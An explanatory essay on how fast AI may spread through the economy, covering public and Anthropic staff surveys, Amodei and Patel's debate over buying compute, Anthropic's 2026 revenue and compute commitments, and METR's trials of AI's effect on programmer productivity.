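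The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults online in August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees. The questions separated what AI will be able to do from how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how quickly displaced workers will find new jobs. Half of the public sample answered questions about 2027 and the other half about 2030, while all the employees answered questions about 2030.

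The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They parted over the future:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

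The second and third rows cover only employed US adults, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

The researchers then used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more to that gap than anything else.

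Amdahl's law shows how such beliefs affect growth forecasts. If AI did 28% of someone's work in a quarter of the time, the whole job would go about 1.3 times as fast. If it did 75% of the work that quickly, the job would go about 2.3 times as fast. Two people who agree completely about how economies work could therefore expect very different growth because they disagree about how much of the work AI can do.

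That is close to what Sacher and colleagues concluded. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups seem to agree on how the labor market works but differ in what they expect from AI, probably because they have had different experiences with it.

The survey is less decisive about diffusion than it looks. An employee who finishes a task in a quarter of the time may have a job that suits AI, or may work at a company that has already organized its work around AI. An office worker elsewhere may save little time because the model is poor at her job, or because it has no access to her files. Time savings therefore reflect both the model's ability and the company's adoption of it, which the researchers wanted to separate.

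The 5.4% also needs care because the researchers inferred it from answers to other questions. They didn't ask people to forecast growth, and many would probably have dismissed a number more than twice the usual rate. The researchers could use only the 3,259 people who had answered every necessary question, about 60% of the half of the sample asked about 2030. This excluded people who answered "don't know", so the figure describes Americans with opinions about AI. It changed little when Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September. Their answers implied 5.6%, although the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%.

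Keen users are more like Anthropic's staff than like the public. The Decoder reported that half of the Claude users in another Anthropic survey thought AI could already handle half their work. People who get little out of Claude are less likely to be using it when a survey appears, so this result is better evidence about enthusiasts than about offices. The Decoder added that work is usually more than a sum of tasks, because knowledge also has to pass between tasks.

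### Slower than Amodei, inside Anthropic

McCrory and Clark both expect AI to matter enormously, but their growth forecasts have been much lower than Amodei's 10% to 20%. At Harvard, McCrory estimated that today's models, used as they are today, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth as they spread over a decade, leaving workers about 20% more productive than they would otherwise have been. Adding that to the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth forecast of 1.7% gives about 3.5%. He deliberately left out better models, so the estimate is closer to a floor than to a prediction. The economist Jason Furman, who shared the stage with him, thought the parts of the economy that nobody can yet automate might hold back overall growth.

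The scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* are compatible with both men's views. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it, and growth is twice the normal rate. Growth reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, where AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work and firms adopt it quickly. A chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) shows that by January 2030 the US economy would be about 8% larger than without AI in the middle scenario and about 32% larger in the extreme one. Anthropic doesn't say which scenario is more likely.

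Clark told Cowen in March 2025 that he expected the American economy to be growing 3% to 5% a year in ten years' time. He said AI would quickly transform only a small part of the economy at first, while large parts such as healthcare would be slow to adopt it. Cowen thought Clark's estimate was too high and expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Clark admitted that he had repeatedly underestimated AI. In June 2026 he told *Odd Lots* that he couldn't reconcile what he saw at Anthropic with the world staying normal for long. But Nolan reports that in September Clark still thought AI would spread more slowly than most people assume.

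He had told Cowen that he would prove too cautious if AI could automate and build factories, with each round of growth feeding the next, but he doubted this would happen soon. He said that whenever AI researchers had moved from the digital world to the physical one, they had run into thousands of small problems that together stopped them, as the makers of self-driving cars had found.

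## Revenue forecasts and the purchase of computing power

Amodei's best answer to predictions of slow adoption is Anthropic's revenue growth. He told Patel that revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He said the company added another few billion in January 2026. He guessed that growth would slow "somewhat" during the year but remain fast.

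These are annualized figures for the end of each year. Anthropic recorded $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. That is consistent with the annualized figures, because a company whose annualized revenue climbs smoothly from $1 billion to $10 billion collects only about $3.9 billion over the year. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that recorded revenue in 2025 was about 12 times that of 2024. Both measures therefore support the claim of tenfold growth.

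### What revenue can and can't show

A firm's bill rises with its use of AI, unlike its answer to a survey. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest. Sacra also reports that net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Most of the growth therefore came from firms that were already paying and used Claude far more.

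It is less clear how far this growth extends beyond programming. Two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, and some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both tools for programmers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February, perhaps a fifth of the company's total. Many firms that buy Claude in other ways also use it to write code.

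Anthropic's dependence on a few customers is a smaller problem than it was. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported that even without its two largest customers, Anthropic's business had grown more than elevenfold in a year. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together supplied about 25%. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. But these figures don't separate coding from other work, so most of those customers could still be software departments.

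Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. In June, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) described "sticker shock" among companies that had seen their AI bills. It cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Some of Anthropic's revenue may therefore come from experiments that customers will abandon. Some may also come from firms that switched from OpenAI, which raises Anthropic's revenue without spreading AI further.

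Revenue can also understate how far AI has spread, because prices are falling. Anthropic's sales are strong evidence that the firms most suited to AI can increase their use of it extremely fast, but much weaker evidence about how fast everyone else can.

### Patel's challenge

Two months before the February interview, Amodei had stressed that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel couldn't reconcile this with Amodei's timetable. He argued that an AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so anyone who expects one within three years should want the biggest data center possible. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute to run a real country of geniuses.

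Amodei answered that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so a company must decide in early 2026 how much compute to pay for in 2027, before it knows how much its customers will buy. Anthropic started 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue. Tenfold growth each year would bring that to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order compute costing $1 trillion a year from then on. The table compares that cost with what Anthropic would earn if growth were slower or later.

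| Growth from $10 billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Against a bill of $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | Just covered |
| About ninefold each year | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion short |
| Fivefold each year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion short |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion short |

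In the second row, which Amodei used as his example, revenue comes to $800 billion. He said "no force on earth" could save the company in that case. Even ninefold growth two years running would bankrupt a company that had bought computing power expecting tenfold growth. He also assumed the contract would last five years, so the total commitment would be $5 trillion.

The example is somewhat exaggerated, because no company would plan to spend all its revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei described a more realistic AI company, using invented numbers. It spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of that compute serves customers, who pay the company $150 billion, and the other half is used to train new models. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would buy $667 billion of compute. If revenue grew fivefold a year and reached only $250 billion, the company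 would be $417 billion short. A shortfall that large would still be ruinous, so the argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

Amodei's unusual view of profit follows from the same model. He sees profit mostly as a sign that a company underestimated demand, because it buys its compute before it knows what demand will be. If customers want only half of what the company expected, it earns $75 billion and loses $25 billion, but has plenty of spare compute for research. It breaks even when demand is a third below the forecast. If demand is 50% higher than expected, it earns $225 billion and makes a profit of $125 billion, but has only $25 billion of compute left for training.

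A company that buys too little compute loses sales and has to cut back on research, but one that buys far too much can go bankrupt. Amodei's caution is therefore compatible with expecting fast progress. He puts the odds of the country of geniuses arriving within three years at about 50%, which is too low to stake the company on. He pointed out that a company that bought compute expecting the geniuses in mid-2027 would also go bankrupt if they came in mid-2028. The one-to-five-year delay he expects for diffusion adds to the risk, but uncertainty about the technology would be enough to justify his caution.

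Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would be much better than $300 billion. Patel's best reply was that it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but he thinks the returns to training diminish, so the last few hundred billion dollars would improve a model much less than the first few hundred billion. The strength of Patel's reply depends on how far behind a cautious company could fall before its customers left, which Amodei didn't say.

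Amodei also argues as if revenue were the only way to pay for computing power. Investors can cover a shortfall if they still believe in the company. They might well have covered $20 billion, but nobody could have counted on them to cover $750 billion.

### Gigawatts for the whole industry

Patel then argued that Amodei should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, even on the longest version of his timetable. Amodei wouldn't discuss Anthropic's own plans, but he said the industry was on the course Patel described. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). He expected this to triple each year and put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt.

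He was doing the sums in his head. In the table, the first cost column covers only the data centers built that year. The second adds those built since the start of 2026, because their owners would still be paying for them.

| Year | New capacity | Yearly cost of that year's capacity | Yearly cost of all capacity since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $0.1–0.2 trillion | $0.1–0.2 trillion |
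| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $0.3–0.6 trillion | $0.4–0.8 trillion |
| 2028 | About 100 gigawatts | $1.0–1.5 trillion | $1.4–2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | About 300 gigawatts | $3.0–4.5 trillion | $4.4–6.8 trillion |

Amodei concluded that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His numbers support that for 2029, but for 2028 only at the top of the range and only if the older data centers count.

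The gigawatt projections also fit badly with Amodei's own slow case for revenue, in which the industry earns low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 while paying more than $1 trillion a year for compute. Spending that far beyond revenue is the mistake he said would bankrupt Anthropic. Amazon and Google could subsidize AI from their other businesses for a while, but companies that sell only AI could not. If revenue looked that weak in 2027, the industry would presumably stop tripling its construction and never build the gigawatts in the last two rows. Amodei did suspect some competitors of carelessness, saying he got the impression that they hadn't "written down the spreadsheet".

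At the time of the interview, Ma reported, Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that by October all three had raised their plans, to $220 billion, $205 billion and $145 billion, and that Microsoft planned about $170 billion. The four plans total about $740 billion. Amodei's estimate for 2026, spread over five years of use, comes to between $0.5 trillion and $1.1 trillion, so he seems to have had the scale about right.

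His growth rate looks too high. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). An increase to $740 billion is 80%, far short of tripling. The comparison is rough because other companies are building too, and not all of this money goes to AI.

The longer-term commitments are even larger. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, cited Bloomberg's count of commitments by these four companies and Oracle. The count includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

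### Growth in 2026

Anthropic grew much faster in early 2026 than Amodei had guessed, but its growth then slowed. Sacra summarized the quarterly results from the company's October securities filing and the amendment filed a week later. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the compute cost for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
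|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Growing tenfold in a year requires growth of 78% a quarter. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the first half of the year and much slower in the third quarter, when it was growing at a rate of a bit less than fivefold a year.

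Growth in Anthropic's annualized revenue has continued to slow. Fortune (2026) put the figure at $47 billion in May. It reached $65 billion in July and about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The last increase was 25% in three or four months, a pace that would roughly double revenue in a year. If that pace continues, Anthropic will end 2026 at a little over $90 billion, about ten times its level at the start of the year. Amodei's guess that growth would slow therefore looks right only for the second half of the year.

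Lower prices and discounts explain little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz blamed a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and mentioned claims that demand is weaker in summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

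If Mowshowitz is right about the models, customers notice within a few months which one is better and move their spending to it. That is very fast diffusion, but it occurs among firms that already know how to use AI. It also means that one company could slow down without the whole industry slowing down.

Even $81 billion is small compared with the forecast it is supposed to support. It is about 0.14% of the $60 trillion that Amodei says all the world's labor is worth.

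### The shortage

Anthropic ran short of compute within months of the interview. In May Amodei told its developer conference that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x", VentureBeat reported. The 80x figure was first-quarter growth, when revenue and usage roughly tripled, scaled up to a full year. He blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute".

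In February he had described the plan differently, telling Patel that Anthropic had bought enough computing power for some very good outcomes but not enough to "capture the full 10x a year". If that description was more accurate, Anthropic would have run short even at its usual growth rate.

The shortage pushed Anthropic into renting compute from Elon Musk, who owns one of its competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Between May and October, Anthropic signed deals with Musk's company SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the arrangement will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and warns that SpaceX could withdraw before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready.

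In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Another $2 billion of costs came from a program that matches employees' donations, and without that expense Anthropic would have made a profit.

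Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, a long contract for the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion, and the shortage cost the company about $1.7 billion that quarter, or 10% of its revenue. That would be painful but far from threatening the company's survival. The shortage may have done more harm by preventing Anthropic from serving some customers and running some experiments, losses that don't appear in its accounts.

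The second quarter fits Amodei's theory of profit well. Demand was higher than he had planned for, so Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute, compared with $1.50 in his hypothetical example, and it made a profit two years before the date it had given investors. But the theory leaves out the fact that a company with too little compute can often buy more at short notice if it is willing to pay for it, as the third quarter showed.

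### The bet Anthropic has made since

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centers in the United States. A year later its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, including the $417 billion of leases in the October filing. Nearly all of the total was for compute and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for compute.

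The payments are spread over almost 20 years, which makes this less like the reckless purchase Amodei warned against than it sounds. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October already exceeded that. The company expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. It would need revenue about 45% above October's level just to pay that bill. Keeping the proportions in Amodei's example would take a little more than double October's revenue, and either increase would be very slow growth by his standards.

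Cape Fear Advisors also count $213.8 billion in commitments that are less firm because they depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with a right to terminate. Other contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of compute whether or not it uses that amount.

Anthropic's customers have committed much less money to it than it has committed to computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue yet to come, about two months' sales at October's rate. The danger Amodei described to Patel is therefore real, even though the company has kept its near-term bills affordable.

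Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The offering and a private sale together raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The September reserves and the money from these sales would together cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate. But investors provided so much because revenue had grown so fast, and they would probably provide much less after a bad year.

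So far, Amodei looks right to have been cautious about buying $1 trillion a year of computing power, the purchase he and Patel debated. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its pace since July, it will be about $175 billion to $225 billion at the end of 2027, slightly below the fivefold row in his example. At that level, a compute bill of $1 trillion a year would have destroyed the company. For the purchase to look wise, annualized revenue would have to grow by about 70% a quarter until the end of 2027, roughly three times its pace since July.

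Patel's challenge seems more convincing when applied to a smaller increase in compute. Anthropic could probably have ordered twice as much for 2026 without endangering itself, and would have used most of it. Amodei has since moved somewhat toward Patel's position by signing contracts that only make sense if demand keeps growing for years. Mowshowitz thinks even these contracts won't provide enough compute.

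## Software engineering: what has been measured

Programmers adopted AI before almost anyone else, so their work is the earliest test of all three views of the delay. Amodei would expect output to rise within months of each better model. Patel would expect programmers to use the models heavily and still have to do much of the job themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much more code to bring little benefit until firms had changed how they review it and decide what to build.

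### Who writes the code

Amodei made his forecast about code on 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, in answer to a question about jobs. He thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He listed tasks that programmers would still have to do, such as choosing the overall design, fitting new code to other people's and judging whether a program was secure. As long as such tasks remained, he said, AI would make programmers more productive, though he expected it to take over those tasks eventually.

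So he was right to tell Patel that he had never forecast the loss of 90% of programmers' jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that what he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs, and its photo caption changed "may" to "will". But Amodei also misdated the forecast, telling Patel he had made it eight or nine months earlier, when it had been eleven. If his date were correct, the deadline would have been November or December 2025 instead of 10 September, and by then Claude was writing more of the code.

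In the month of the real deadline, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputed this. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Claude's share across the company was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were counted.

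In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, went further and wrote that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, Fortune (2026) reported. He had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days, all written by Claude. Anthropic later published a more careful figure of over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The true share was probably a little higher, because the count missed some of Claude's work and included files that ordinary software generates automatically. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, found the 90% figure in Anthropic's October securities filing, and Infobae (October 2026) specified that it was over 90% of code contributions in September.

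| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 70–90% | Amodei | Code written, not defined further |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny | Code, not defined further |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic | Merged lines |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's securities filing | Code contributions |

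By the stricter counts, the forecast probably came true at Anthropic between eight months and a year late. That is a fairly small error for a prediction that sounded outlandish in March 2025. Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei had declared the forecast true when it wasn't, and advised against trusting his offhand remarks about such figures too much. In the table, the informal claims are higher than the measured shares that followed them, which supports that advice.

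Amodei hadn't limited the forecast to Anthropic, though, and for code in general it had not come true by the deadline. In April 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in his company's files, and Sundar Pichai of Google said AI had suggested well over 30% of Google's new code. Neither company was near 90% five months later. By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google's production code, about the level Anthropic had reached a year earlier.

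### A trial in which AI slowed people down

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time programmers save. The best-known attempt to measure that is a randomized trial by the nonprofit METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers who worked on open-source software, which anyone may read and help to write. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

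Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

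Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and on average they expected an even larger speedup of nearly 40%.

The recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the model's help added little, and the model lacked unwritten knowledge that they had. Patel complained about this missing knowledge when discussing his podcast, but he thought programming was the occupation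 with the most complete written record.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other programmers. Sixteen people is a small sample, and someone starting a new program or working in an unfamiliar codebase might well have worked faster with AI. But the gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed matters beyond this group, because most claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much faster they are.

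The programmers in the trial adopted a tool before it helped them, whereas Amodei expects adoption to trail what the models can do. Many kept using the tool, and some said that working with AI took less effort even when it wasn't faster. So a survey in the first half of 2025 could have recorded rapid adoption among experienced programmers who were getting less done.

Patel conveyed the trial's main point but misdescribed its measurement. He said that the programmers' output, and how much of it was "actually merged back in", showed a 20% drop. Becker and colleagues measured time per task instead, because counts of output can mislead. Patel's figure is still close, since people who take 19% longer on each task finish about 16% fewer tasks in the same time. More seriously, he used a trial of early-2025 tools to question what Amodei was seeing in February 2026, by which time the tools had changed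 a great deal.

### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

Eleven days after Patel published the interview, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which it had begun in August 2025. The trial included 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code.

| Group | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
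|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial on its own doesn't establish that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did, and that the estimates are too low because people had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which also discouraged participation. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

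Keeping even one task out of a trial can make the estimated time savings far too low. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI would halve the total time, from 38 hours to about 19. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

The study had other problems. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown, and began redesigning the study.

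*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and tries to account for the missing people and tasks. Its author found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall in METR's results. Under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing people and tasks, the estimated speed-up was about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because nobody knows what the missing tasks were like, but the estimate suggests that the average programmer in this group was not yet several times faster in late 2025.

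Researchers can avoid withheld tasks by assigning the work themselves. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI features finished about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide. But in this design the researchers have to pick the task, and a programmer new to a problem may gain more from AI than one who has worked on the codebase for years. METR was considering returning to this design.

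The refusals are also evidence about adoption. Within about a year, many experienced programmers went from trying these tools to turning down paid work that didn't allow them. One compared working without them to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This is very fast diffusion by historical standards, and it supports Amodei's view, at least for the occupation he knows best. But the first trial is a reason not to treat adoption as a measure of benefit.

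### Four times as fast, or a fifth faster?

When Patel raised the trial, Amodei said that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity. Yet he gave a modest estimate, guessing that coding models provided a "total factor speed up" of 15% to 20%, meaning that the company's work as a whole moved that much faster. He said the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier, which was too small to matter.

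By June 2026 his estimate of the speed-up had risen to 20% to 30%, according to the summary of his figures in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He put the speed-up a year earlier at 10% to 15%, which conflicts with what he told Patel, because it would then have had to drop to 5% by August 2025. He was evidently estimating on the spot. Still, Amodei has strong reasons to exaggerate how much Claude helps programmers, so a low number from him is more believable than a high one would be.

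Amodei's staff gave much higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that programmers overestimate their gains from AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August Risk Report described internal AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

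A fourfold gain for individuals and a 25% gain for the company could both be true, because research also requires time on expensive chips and waiting for experiments to finish. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up about 27% of the process fourfold and nothing else, the whole process goes 25% faster. Making that same part eight times as fast would raise the gain only to 30%. The 27% is the share that makes the two numbers agree, and nobody has measured it. The example shows why a much better coding model might barely change the company's pace until AI takes over more of the process.

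Anthropic has met one such limit in code review. Claude can produce changes faster than people can read them, so an automated Claude reviewer checks each one. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so it still needs other ways to catch the rest.

### More code, and how much more progress?

The amount of code has grown far faster than any estimate of productivity. The eightfold rise in code per engineer that Clark described was for the second quarter of 2026. Infobae, citing the securities filing, reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not count the same things. If they do, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and nothing else about the company suggests that its engineers became five times as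 useful in that time.

METR's first trial shows how counting lines of code can mislead. When AI was allowed, programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they also took 19% longer. Measured by lines per hour worked, productivity would have appeared to rise by almost a quarter, even though the same tasks were taking more time. Code can be longer without doing more, and agents make it easy to write code of little value.

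Time saved is a better measure, but it can also overstate progress, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of salary. Having fewer errors is worth something, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time.

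In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the 26% figure means little without an outside check, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

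By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and to organizational investment.

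Google's report is the best evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without getting better models sooner. AI may still have helped, because progress might have slowed without it as the easy improvements ran out. But in an interview published soon afterwards, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Neither company has published a comparison of similar projects with and without AI, which would be better evidence than either statement.

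### Patel's missing renaissance

If programmers are producing more, the extra software should be visible somewhere. Patel couldn't see it in February, but commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub have since risen sharply. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, recorded roughly one billion commits in all of 2025. Anthropic noted that by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

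People can't be typing most of that. The billion commits made in 2025 come to about 19 million a week, and if people kept up that rate, they would account for only 7% of the mid-2026 total. By this crude count, AI and other automated tools may have been making more than 90% of GitHub commits about a year after the start of Amodei's window. The change would have been sudden, because in February METR put Claude Code, one of several such agents, at about 4% of commits.

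But an agent may commit its work every few minutes, so the number of commits doesn't measure how many features were added, and a thousand commits can go into a program that nobody ever opens. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months to April 2026. It estimated value by comparing tasks with freelance job postings, so the figures reflect what the work would have cost to buy, not whether anyone outside the project benefited.

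Some of the new software would be hard for Patel to notice. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools for themselves and to clean up problems they had put off for years. A small firm might replace a spreadsheet with a program that only its bookkeeper uses. Patel was asking about features that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the best evidence would be a jump in the number of new programs that people keep using or pay for. The sharp rise in GitHub commits shows more activity, but not whether people use or pay for what gets built, so his question about results remains open.

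### Demand for engineers

Amodei expects demand for software engineers to eventually fall by 90%, but in June he guessed that the software industry would grow. He thought companies whose main advantage was having written complicated software would lose that advantage, while those with loyal customers or specialist knowledge could do well. Investors had been more pessimistic. The release of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, reduced the value of software companies by $285 billion.

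A larger industry could still employ fewer engineers. In June Amodei described the beginnings of this at Anthropic, where AI made most engineers more productive but it might be better to give some engineers' work entirely to the AI. He also said there was plenty of demand for engineers who spend part of their time with customers, but admitted that not every programmer could move into that role.

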